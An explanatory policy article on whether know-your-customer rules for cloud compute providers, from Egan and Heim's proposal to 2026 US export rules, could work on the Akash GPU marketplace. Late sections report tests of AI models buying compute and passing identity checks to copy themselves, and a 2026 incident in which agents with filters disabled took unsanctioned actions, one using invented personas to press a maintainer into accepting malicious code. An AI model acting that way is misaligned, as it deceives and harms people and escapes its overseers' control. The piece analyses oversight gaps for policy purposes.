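# Akash Network and know-your-customer rules for cloud compute providers

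## How Akash rents out computing power, and what a customer check is

Akash Network is an online marketplace for computing power, which people in AI policy call "compute". Independent owners, from data centres to people with a gaming computer at home, rent out processors, memory and storage to customers who run websites, game servers or AI models. The most sought-after machines have graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI. Akash keeps its orders and contracts on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It is also permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol can buy or sell without a company's approval. This is in tension with proposals made in 2023 and 2024, first by researchers and then by the US Department of Commerce, that cloud companies should check who rents their machines.

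Such checks come from banking, where they are called "know your customer" (KYC). When a US bank opens an account, it must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, then verify them, usually against a passport, driving licence or database. It keeps the records for years after the account closes. The bank also monitors the account, and if the activity looks like money laundering or fraud, it files a report with the Treasury without telling the customer. These checks rely on a single institution that the customer cannot bypass. Whether Akash has anything similar depends on how a rental works.

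### Who takes part

Akash calls the customer a "tenant". Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* defines the provider as the entity that hosts the tenant's application. "Akash provider" is a clearer name, because US cloud rules use "provider" for the party that has to check customers. To become an Akash provider, a hardware owner publishes capacity, prices and location on the blockchain and runs software that watches for orders.

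Validators check each transaction and add it to the blockchain. There are about 100 of them, according to Daodu (2026) in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*. Holders of the network's token, AKT, vote on changes to the software and the rules. Auditors vouch for Akash providers that have passed a security audit, and a tenant can restrict an order to machines that a chosen auditor has signed for. The marketplace has no equivalent role for vetting tenants.

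Much of Akash's code comes from Overclock Labs. Blockworks' *Greg Osuri*, a profile of the company's chief executive, describes Overclock Labs as Akash's creator and largest contributor. The company's web console makes it easy for newcomers to start using Akash. A separate body in the Cayman Islands runs the main Akash website, according to the Decentralized Cloud Foundation's *Privacy Policy* of January 2023. These facts don't establish which of the two organizations the law would treat as the seller of the service.

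### One rental, step by step

The tenant starts with a container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) and a configuration file that specifies the hardware, the maximum the tenant will pay, and sometimes a region. Submitting the file posts an order on the blockchain. The order makes the resource requirements public, as Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* explains, so anyone can see that a certain wallet address wants, for example, eight GPUs. A wallet address is a string of characters derived from a cryptographic key. Anyone can generate one instantly with free software, without giving a name. The computer that relays the order to the network can also see the IP address it came from, but tenants can use their own relay instead, an option that Beauchamp advertises in *Introducing Console Air* to people who hold their own keys.

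Providers then compete in an auction to offer the tenant a lower price. Each provider's software compares the order with its free machines and bids automatically, and most bids arrive within 30 to 120 seconds. The tenant sees each bidder's price, location and features and can look up its uptime record, while the bidder sees only the tenant's wallet address and a list of the hardware requested.

The tenant picks a bid and signs the acceptance with the wallet's key. About six seconds later, the blockchain records a lease, the agreement between the tenant and the chosen Akash provider. Validators check that the signature is valid and the transaction follows the protocol's rules, but they don't check the tenant's legal name.

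Tenants pay through escrow, an account that the protocol controls. The tenant deposits ACT, a credit worth about a dollar, and pays a fixed amount for every block, a batch of transactions added to the ledger roughly every six seconds. In Akash's example, the bid is 0.01 ACT per block. At 600 blocks an hour, the machine costs 6 ACT an hour, or 4,320 ACT for a 30-day month. According to Akash Network, the provider may withdraw its earnings at any time and may close the lease once the deposit runs out. These payments are also visible to everyone. Akash Network's *Console*, a draft proposal on billing, notes that tenants who pay from a wallet can follow them on a blockchain-scanning website.

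The payer and the user can be different people. Since an upgrade in October 2025, any funded account can pay into the escrow of someone else's deployment. Murty's *Akash Mainnet 14* presents this as a way for grant programmes and corporate purchasing departments to sponsor computing without controlling it. A check on where the money came from could therefore identify the sponsor and miss the person running the software.

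The Akash provider finds out what it will be running only after all this. The tenant's software sends it a document called the manifest over a direct encrypted connection, without putting it on the blockchain. The manifest contains the full specification of the service, its settings, and any credentials needed to fetch a private container. The Akash provider then starts the container and sends the tenant a web address for reaching it.

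By this point, the Akash provider knows the tenant's wallet address, the IP address that sent the manifest and exactly what software the tenant is running, but not the tenant's name. In a standard deployment, according to Akash Network's *Confidential Compute*, the provider's operating system also has full access to the container's memory, so its owner could read the tenant's data, prompts or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). At least one Akash provider, an EU company, is legally required to keep records on its tenants. Digital Frontier's *VAT Evidence Telemetry* describes how the company logs each tenant's IP address and claimed wallet address, then replaces the raw IP address with a scrambled code after a set period. The company keeps these records as evidence of where its customers are for value-added tax, not to establish who they are.

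### Cards, wallets and names

The rental described above is for tenants with their own wallet, but most spending through Akash Console, the web console, is by credit card. Akash Network's *Console Split*, a proposal from April 2026, put the credit card share at over 85 percent. That figure excludes tenants who rent through the command line or their own programs. The proposal was to divide the Console into two applications, and wallet users had until 18 May 2026 to move to the new one, Console Air. Both applications reach the same Akash providers on the same chain.

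| | Akash Console | Console Air |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Email, Google or GitHub account | The tenant's own wallet |
| Payment | Card, through the payment company Stripe | AKT, which the tenant converts into ACT |
| Who signs the transactions | The Console, on the tenant's behalf | The tenant |
| Who runs the application | Hosted at Akash's web address | The tenant can run a private copy |

Paying by card provides a weak identity check. The bank that issued the card has normally done KYC on the cardholder, and Stripe holds the invoice data, so an investigator with a court order could start from those records. But the split proposal identifies a managed user by an email address and password, or by a login from another service. Neither the proposal nor the onboarding guide describes asking for an identity document or screening tenants against sanctions lists. A working card links the payment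 to someone's account, but the user may not be the account holder, for example if the card is stolen.

Akash's trial credit buys too little computing power to train a worrying model. Akash Network's *Console* (2025), a design from July 2025, would have made new users enter a valid card before receiving $100 of credit. The trial credit has since fallen to $1, and Akash Network's *Quick Start* tells users to add a payment method if they want access to every type of GPU. Akash Network's home page advertises an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at $1.33 an hour, so $1 would pay for 45 minutes.

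Overclock Labs asks for names and mentions sanctions only when dealing with sellers. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) cover Homenode, a programme through which people rent out the Nvidia RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming card in their home computer. Owners must give a name, an email address and a wallet address. They must also declare that they are not on the US Treasury's sanctions list and are not citizens of, or connecting from, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or certain other sanctioned territories. Owners make this declaration by accepting the terms, whereas a bank would have to check it.

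The direct route doesn't involve even that promise. The split proposal describes Console Air as having "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain", and a tenant who runs a private copy has no website operator to answer to. If anyone asks for a legal name, it is probably the business that sells the tokens. Akash Network's *Console Air Onboarding* suggests buying AKT on Coinbase, Kraken, Crypto.com or Osmosis. Coinbase, Kraken and Crypto.com verify their customers under financial rules. Osmosis is a decentralised exchange, where a wallet trades against a pool of tokens and nobody opens an account. A tenant can also receive tokens from another person. So a tenant can rent a GPU on Akash without anyone, inside or outside the network, learning who they are.

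### Hiding the workload from the machine's owner

An Akash provider's ability to see inside a container matters for KYC because the last of a bank's duties is to notice and report suspicious activity. In 2026 Akash began letting tenants block that view. Osuri's *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* announced that containers could run inside a "trusted execution environment", a sealed-off area of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts. The machine's owner sees only scrambled data, even with full administrator rights and physical access. The tenant adds one line to the configuration file, and only Akash providers with suitable hardware can then bid. If the environment includes a GPU, data moving between the processor and GPU is also encrypted, and the GPU's performance counters are switched off because readings of how hard each part of a chip is working can reveal what it is doing.

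Osuri acknowledges that asking for a protected environment doesn't prove that the tenant got one. Proof requires attestation, a hardware-signed report that the tenant can check against the chip maker's certificates. The launch demonstration left this step out. Akash's documentation now describes how to request such a report, but still labels the whole feature experimental. Osuri also warned that few machines supported the feature yet and that tenants might receive no bids.

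Large AI containers may also fail to start because they have to unpack into the protected memory. On Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, data travels between GPUs unencrypted, which is a problem for models too large for one GPU. Osuri writes that the newer Blackwell generation fixes this.

Confidential computing doesn't change the start of a rental. An Akash provider could still refuse a tenant who won't give a name, and it still sees the tenant's wallet address, how much hardware they rent and for how long. It can also see what the container holds at the start, because for now the container has to come from a public registry. After that, the provider can't see what data and models the program loads or what it does with them. If confidential computing becomes common on Akash, providers could still comply with a duty to identify tenants, but not with a duty to inspect their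 work.

### The size of the network, and the move to Solana

Akash's publicity is mostly about price. Its home page compares its price of $1.33 an hour for an H100 with $3.93 at Amazon's cloud service, and offers anything up to "massive interconnected training clusters". Daodu relays Akash's statement that spending on compute reached a record in the first quarter of 2026, but neither the prices nor the spending record shows how many machines are available to rent.

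SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, tested Akash for ClusterMAX 2.0, its late-2025 rating of GPU clouds. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel reported "a supposed 64 active providers" but could not rent even one H200 or H100. They then tried older AMD chips and Nvidia gaming cards, and gave up after waiting a few hours for a bid on an RTX 4090. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads", but thought it could climb the rankings quickly if it fixed the worst problems.

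This was one buyer on one occasion, about a year ago, and supply on a marketplace changes. Homenode has opened since then and may have added gaming cards. Still, the largest AI models train on many thousands of data-centre chips at once, and a network that could not supply even one in late 2025 was far from able to host such a training run. A rule that covered only very large customers would have applied to few on Akash.

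On 2 November 2026, *Akash Announces Migration to Solana* (Akash Network, 2026) announced that the project would leave its own blockchain for Solana, a much larger one that many projects share. Token holders had just finished voting on the move, with 97.3 percent in favour on a turnout of 69.4 percent. Cost is one attraction, because Akash currently has to pay its own validators, whereas it expects Solana fees for the whole marketplace to total 0.075 SOL a day, about $7 at the price Daodu gives.

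AKT holders have so far approved moving only the token to Solana. Moving the marketplace requires a second vote, which has no date. The plan first calls for a trial of at least six weeks with 25 or more operators, followed by a 14-day rehearsal. As of early December 2026, leases are still recorded on Akash's own chain. Once they move, Solana's validators will record them along with every other Solana project's transactions, and the hundred or so validators who now work only for Akash will no longer be among the parties a regulator might approach.

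## Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal and its fit with a GPU marketplace

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies check the identity of any customer who rents enough compute to train one of the world's most capable AI models. Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, wrote it with sellers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon in mind. They don't discuss decentralised marketplaces, so applying the scheme to Akash means extrapolating from their argument.

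Two worries led Egan and Heim to propose know-your-customer rules for cloud compute providers. Since October 2022 the US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and no US cloud company had to verify who its customers were. They also feared that future models, wherever developers trained them, might help people carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons. If a government knew who was renting the most compute, it could at least contact them.

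### How the scheme would work

The checks would apply only above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the training compute of GPT-4 or Claude 2, then the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, a level that would cover only a handful of models. Government and industry would then review the threshold regularly, with reason to lower it if training methods became more efficient and to raise it if society's defences improved. Two months later, Heim and Egan's comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), endorsed a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which a presidential order had just adopted.

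A cloud company can measure a customer's compute from its billing records. It charges by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour) and knows how fast each type of chip is, so it can convert hours into operations without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim propose that it keep a running total, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

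The customer, nearly always a company, would have to supply proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of its directors and board members. It would also have to identify its key staff and its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least 25 percent of it, and give their dates of birth, home addresses and government identification numbers. The cloud company would verify the answers against government registries and ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it.

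Cloud companies would report high-risk customers to the government. Signs of high risk include being on a US sanctions list, having owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, using money from an unclear source, and requesting far more compute than today's leading models need. A report would not automatically end the rental. To stop rentals, Egan and Heim proposed changing the export rules so that a cloud company would need a licence to sell above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted organisations.

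A new unit in the Department of Commerce would design the rules with industry, update them and enforce them. Egan and Heim cited banking as a warning about weak enforcement. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Egan and Heim also wanted other countries to adopt matching rules, since a scheme confined to the US could drive customers abroad. They suggested an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. If diplomacy failed, the US could threaten to withhold chips.

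### Why they would regulate the cloud and not only the chip

Egan and Heim's main argument for acting through cloud companies is that a seller can measure a rental and stop it. Once a chip has left the US, nobody can recall it or prevent its buyer from combining it with thousands of others, whereas a cloud customer gets only temporary use of a chip. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which would cost US companies business and encourage China to build its own supply. They preferred to find out who was renting what and to add restrictions as risks appeared.

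*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expanded this idea into a general role for cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records, verify who their customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines already do similar work when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some board.

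On Akash, the owner of a machine can always stop a rental by switching the machine off. The tenant can then place the same order again, under a new wallet if necessary, and the next owner to bid will probably not know what happened. No company can ban the tenant from the whole network by closing their account, because a tenant who rents directly doesn't have an account.

### How much renting it takes to reach the threshold

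Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. Heim and Egan assume that 40 percent of the capacity does useful work, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The number of GPU-hours for a run the size of GPT-4's is then:

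2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 14.6 million

The table compares some smaller rentals with that figure, using the $1.33 an hour that Akash advertises for an H100.

| Rental | GPU-hours | Share of threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s for a week | 1,344 | 0.009% | $1,800 |
| 512 H100s for 30 days | 369,000 | 2.5% | $490,000 |
| 1,000 H100s for 10 months | 7.3 million | 50% | $9.7 million |
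| 1,000 H100s for 20 months | 14.6 million | 100% | $19.4 million |

A tenant who rents a standard server of eight H100s for a week reaches about one ten-thousandth of the threshold, and would have to rent it for more than two centuries to reach it in full. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be nearly five times higher.

Converting hours to operations gives only a rough figure, because the seller has to guess how efficiently the customer uses the chips. Heim and colleagues treat a customer's total as an upper limit on the size of any single job. Developers also run many experiments before and during a big training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use is two to four times that of the training run itself. A meter on the customer's whole account would therefore tend to reach the threshold before any single training run did. On Akash this is hypothetical for now, because H100s have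 been hard to find there.

### Orders that no salesperson sees

Egan and Heim expected to rely little on the meter because they thought a cloud company would usually know about a very large order in advance. Chips were scarce, developers wanted thousands of them in one tightly connected cluster, and a contract worth tens of millions of dollars went through sales staff, who might already check whether the customer could pay. They said a customer who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate. With 512 H100s, it would take over three years to reach a threshold the size of GPT-4's training run, so a salesperson would hear from a serious customer long before the customer reached it.

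Akash sells compute through software, so providers and tenants don't have to speak to each other. It also removes the commercial reason for providers to ask tenants questions. A cloud company that bills monthly wants to know that its customer will pay, but an Akash provider takes its fee from money the tenant has already deposited.

The owner of several thousand linked H100s would probably still want to know who was renting all of them, and could insist on talking to the customer first, outside the marketplace if necessary. The assumption about sales staff therefore fails for the orders Akash handles today, but it may hold for the very large orders that Egan and Heim most wanted to catch.

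### One tenant, several wallets

A cloud company can add up a customer's use because every rental goes through the customer's account. An Akash provider has records only of the leases it has won, but the blockchain records every lease. Anyone could write a program that multiplies the number of GPUs in each lease by the lease's duration, totals the results for each wallet address, and flags any address that reaches 50 percent of a threshold.

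In this respect Akash offers more than the conventional cloud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rated cloud companies' billing records as usable today. Their main weakness is that each company's records cover only its own customers, so nobody can see a total across companies. Akash's lease record already gives that total across every seller on the network, and a regulator could read it without anyone's permission.

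But the total covers only one wallet, and one person can hold any number of wallets. A tenant who split a large job across a hundred of them would look like a hundred small customers. A business that rents machines and resells them would also be misread, as one large customer. An investigator might suspect a single owner if several wallets drew their money from the same source or placed identical orders at the same moment. These traces would not reveal the owner's name, though, and a careful tenant could avoid leaving them.

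The lease record also shows only what hardware the tenant reserved, not whether the GPUs were busy, whether they were training a model or running one, or whether machines leased by two wallets were working on the same job. Heim and colleagues would look for clues in power use and network traffic, which the seller can measure. On Akash, a regulator would have to collect those readings from each machine's owner.

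### Splitting an order between sellers

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, so some customers break theirs into smaller sums, a practice called "structuring". Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try the same thing by dividing a project among several cloud companies. They proposed that the companies share information about their customers. Because competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals, Egan and Heim asked the US government for guidance. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

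In their later comment, Heim and Egan proposed requiring companies to share information about customers approaching the threshold. They also wanted the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on how much compute each region was renting, including rentals below the threshold. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country might mean developers there were splitting their orders.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run among companies to stay below the threshold at each one would be difficult in any case. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the one before. If the threshold sits just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next training run among more than ten companies, and few companies have that much capacity to spare.

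Akash makes it much easier to find ten sellers, because a single order goes to every provider, and SemiAnalysis counted 64 that were supposedly active. Finding enough chips is harder. A run ten times the size of GPT-4's would take about 146 million GPU-hours, so 64 Akash providers sharing it equally over six months would each need roughly 520 H100s.

Sharing information would achieve little on Akash unless someone first collected names. Private set intersection matches identifiers, such as a company's tax number. Akash providers have only their tenants' wallet addresses, which are already public, and a tenant who uses a different wallet with each provider will never produce a match. Conventional cloud companies have a milder version of this problem. Ansari considers identity checks straightforward for any one company, but points out that a customer turned away by one company can split the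 work among others or go to another country.

Developers can now train a model across many separate sites, which weakens any scheme that relies on spotting one large cluster. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warned that this makes order-splitting more feasible and that work on customer checks was not keeping up. They also reported that by mid-2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on GPUs scattered across continents. These models were small compared with leading ones and scored below others of similar size. The gap might narrow, since the start-ups were mainly trying to show that such training was possible.

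Kryś and colleagues still expected the largest cloud companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any technique that works. These findings are more than a year old, and the models may have improved substantially since. But spreading a training run over many sites does not by itself reduce the compute it needs. The 14.6 million GPU-hours would still appear in someone's records, but the sellers would be less likely to realise that the hours belonged to a single run.

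### Running models, and AI systems as customers

Egan and Heim's proposal covers only the development of models, not their use. They also acknowledge that some models far below the threshold already raise concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and they leave those models to other safeguards. These are large omissions for Akash, because a tenant can download a capable, publicly released model instead of training one, and many of these models need only a single server to run.

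Heim and colleagues are more open to overseeing deployment. The compute a customer uses to run a model roughly indicates how many copies are running and how fast, so a government could set a limit for that as well. But they are concerned with very large deployments, which would also exclude a tenant with eight GPUs.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim raise the possibility that the customer is itself an AI. They imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and acquires compute to copy itself, and they want checks to ensure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. This fits badly with the rest of the scheme, because a copy of a model may need only a few GPUs and nobody would check a customer that small. Catching such a model would require some check on every customer. Elsewhere, Egan and Heim suggest that the government could combine a light check on all cloud customers with the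 full one above the threshold, though they don't connect this with rogue AI.

Such a check would help only if AI systems couldn't pass it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud company and passing the KYC checks of financial services. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the tests, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60 percent. They were better at obtaining money and compute than at copying themselves onto the machines and staying there. The institute gives no separate score for identity checks, and the tests are simplified, so the 60 percent figure doesn't measure how often a model would fool a real bank.

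Those models are now well out of date. More recent evidence comes from a cybersecurity test that went wrong in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had given AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. The institute's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by the agents, directed at real people and organisations. Out-Law News, a legal news service, reports that the institute found 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no real-world harm. In the most serious case, an agent used invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

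The incident suggests that a 2026 model may invent people when that helps with its task. It doesn't measure how well models pass identity checks, and a made-up online persona is much easier to produce than a passport that matches a government's records. A tenant who rents on Akash with their own wallet needs neither. An AI system could generate the key, write the configuration file and accept a bid by itself, so its main difficulty would be getting the tokens.

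## What US orders and the 2024 Commerce proposal would require

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to check the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and to report foreign customers who were training large AI models. The two duties came from orders issued by two presidents, and one of those orders has since been revoked.

### An order about hackers and an order about AI

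Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to address cyberattacks on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. Foreign hackers were renting US servers to steal data and spy, then moving to new servers before investigators could track them, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that handles export controls. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were.

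Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US sellers of Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) to verify the identities of their foreign customers. IaaS is rented processing, storage or networking that customers can use to run software they choose. The order set no minimum size, which suits its purpose because a hacker may need only one cheap server.

In Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, Joe Biden also directed Commerce to require US cloud providers to report whenever a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The providers would have to make their foreign resellers verify customers and pass on the same reports.

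| | Identity check | Training report |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Order 13984; Order 14110 for foreign resellers | Order 14110 |
| Whom it concerns | All foreign customers | Foreign customers training a large model |
| Minimum size | None | Set by technical conditions |
| When it applies | Before the account opens | Once the seller knows of the training run |

Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order set an interim test for which models counted as large, to apply until Commerce set its own. Training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations and run on machines in a single data centre. Those machines had to be connected by links of over 100 gigabits a second and be capable together of 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so reaching that capacity would take about 100,000 of them in one place. At 40 percent utilisation, they would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in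 about a month.

A training run spread over many Akash providers would not have met the single-data-centre condition, whatever its size. Neither would a run that a large cloud company split between two of its own sites, which was a much more realistic way to train a large model. Commerce could have dropped this condition, because the 2024 proposal left the permanent conditions to a later rule.

### How a cloud company would check its customers

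AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text of the proposed rule. The rule would require each US IaaS provider to write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a procedure for establishing who its customers are. The text doesn't mention decentralised marketplaces, so applying it to Akash is an extrapolation.

The rule is aimed at foreigners, but the company would have to ask every customer for some identifying information to find out who was foreign. Commerce didn't specify which questions to ask. The company would also have to make reasonable efforts to verify any customer's claim to be a "US person", which includes citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anybody located in the United States. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the company would have no further duties for that account.

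The 2024 Commerce proposal would require cloud providers to collect the name, address, email address and telephone number of each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner, and the places from which they would use the service. Providers would also record how they paid, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet address, and the IP addresses from which they used or managed the account, with dates and times. Before opening an account, providers would have to verify these people's identities through documents, other methods or both.

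When an Akash provider bids, the only item on this list it has is the tenant's wallet address. To comply, the provider would have to bid only on orders from wallets whose owners it had already identified.

A customer who failed the check could sometimes keep access, for example with restrictions or closer monitoring. The CIP would have to set out when the company would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when the company would close the account. Each year, the company would have to tell Commerce how many foreign customers remained unverified and when it would cut them off. It would also have to explain how it would stop them from opening new accounts, which blocking a wallet address on Akash would not do.

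Companies would keep the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used. They would also be responsible for their foreign resellers. If Commerce asked for a reseller's CIP, the US company would have ten days to produce it. A company that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have 30 days to end the relationship. A violation could cost $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

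### When a seller would have to report a training run

Whether a training report is required depends on "knowledge", which in US export law covers both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true. A court can infer that awareness from evidence that a seller deliberately avoided the facts.

An IaaS provider would have to report a covered training run within 15 days of learning about it. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the type of chip and the expected start and end dates. It would also describe how the model's weights were protected and list any relevant security breaches from the previous four years.

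Commerce's examples show that it meant the duty to apply widely. The duty would apply when a US company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits, if the company has reason to believe that the developer will use them to train a large model. It would also apply to a project that does not meet the technical conditions at first but does after its training procedure changes.

Egan and Heim wanted a running total of each customer's compute. Commerce came close to requiring one. Each IaaS provider would have to describe the tools it used to detect large training runs, but its duty to report would still depend on what it knew. An Akash provider renting out eight GPUs would have little reason to suspect that they were part of a run on thousands, and it would know even less if the tenant used confidential computing. Providers have ordinary security reasons to offer encrypted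 machines, and conventional cloud companies offer them too, though a regulator might call offering them a deliberate way to avoid knowing.

### Bans, and a way out of the identity checks

The proposal would also let the Secretary of Commerce impose "special measures" against attackers who kept using US cloud services. One would prohibit or restrict accounts for people in a foreign country where many people were using US services for attacks or selling them to attackers. The other would target a specific foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Companies would have at least 180 days to comply, and a measure would lapse after a year unless Commerce extended it.

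These measures depend on someone knowing which accounts belong to the country or person concerned. Akash providers could ignore compute orders from wallets on a published ban list, but a banned tenant could switch to a new wallet.

Companies could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they ran a programme to prevent abuse. They would look for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. Cooperating with investigators, and with other companies on detecting abuse, would count in an applicant's favour. The Commerce Secretary would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before granting an exemption, and could revoke it at any time.

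An exempt company would still have to report training runs. The exemption suits Akash better than the CIP in one way, because watching for abuse doesn't always require knowing a customer's name. However, the programme would need approval from a board or senior manager, trained staff and regular updates. A data centre might meet these requirements, but someone renting out a gaming card at home would not.

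### The main objections

Commerce had asked for comments in September 2021, before it drafted the rule, and received 21. In its discussion, the Bureau of Industry and Security summarises them but does not name most of the commenters. The comments concern the identity checks and special measures, because the training report did not yet exist.

Some commenters thought the checks wouldn't work because capable attackers would know how to evade them. The IP logs, repeat checks and reseller rules in Commerce's draft would make evasion harder in some ways, but none would reliably catch an attacker who used a stolen identity or a front company. The stronger case for the checks is that they would stop careless attackers and leave records for investigators. Akash's direct route leaves fewer records, although the payments are public.

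Cost was another common complaint. Cloud companies had no standard set of questions for new customers and normally asked only for an email address and a payment method, so a CIP would mean new work. Commerce conceded that at least some companies would face compliance costs. In response, it let each company fit its CIP to its size, its services and the risks of its customers, and offered the exemption. Even the smallest seller would still need to collect the full list of information from a foreign customer. If an Akash provider earned a few dollars from a rental, the check could easily cost more than that.

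Commenters wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law. Commerce replied that those laws either didn't protect the information it wanted or contained exceptions that would allow its collection. The draft would also require companies to restrict access to the records, for example by encrypting them. This addresses the legal concern better than the risk of theft, since every company would still hold personal information that thieves might want. US customers would also have to give up some privacy to show that a rule about foreigners didn't apply to them.

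Other commenters warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to companies abroad. Under the draft, the Secretary would have to weigh the competitive harm to US companies before choosing a measure. That review might prevent an unusually costly ban, but it wouldn't stop a customer from leaving to avoid the paperwork. Egan and Heim proposed persuading other countries to adopt matching rules, which Commerce could not do by regulation.

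Many commenters, however, wanted record-keeping duties to cover a broad range of cloud services. Some opposed any exemptions because they thought exemptions would defeat the purpose of Trump's order.

### What the law requires in December 2026

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110, which had called for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. His own Order 13984, the basis for checking foreign customers, remained in force.

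AGORA still listed the 2024 proposal as unfinished in March 2025, and the export rules Commerce issued in January and November 2026 don't complete it. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report to Commerce any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Voluntary reporting would add less if the reports proposed in 2024 were already mandatory.

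Commerce has instead relied on its export controls on chips. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to much of the world. At the same time, it warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew they would train AI for a Chinese customer's military-intelligence or weapons work. The warning gave suppliers a reason to ask about a cloud company's customers but did not create a general duty to identify them.

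Commerce added a narrow customer check in January 2026, when it began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau case by case. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must describe how the recipient will use KYC procedures to keep prohibited parties from renting the chips remotely, and must list the intended remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran or five other destinations. A Chinese data centre that obtained H200s this way could not easily offer them to anonymous tenants on Akash, but the rule would not affect an Akash provider with H200s in Ohio.

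The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House bill, would broaden Commerce's powers by letting it control foreigners' use of restricted chips over the internet, as it already controls shipments of the chips. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's page tracking it. PolicySoup's tracking page lists the bill as being with the Senate Banking Committee.

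The bill doesn't itself require identity checks, but its definition of remote access includes access on a "negligent" basis. If Commerce used the new power to require licences, a seller who never asked where its customers were might be taking a legal risk. The wording leaves unclear whose negligence would count, so the risk to an Akash provider is hard to judge.

Commerce acted on remote access in November without waiting for the Senate. Since 2009 it had held that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of compute to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo,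 such as China. The same requirement applies if the customer is a Chinese-owned company based elsewhere.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though some companies have 90 days to meet certain requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says data centres must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including who owns them. Of current US rules, this comes closest to the checks Egan and Heim wanted, but it covers foreign data centres and a particular group of customers.

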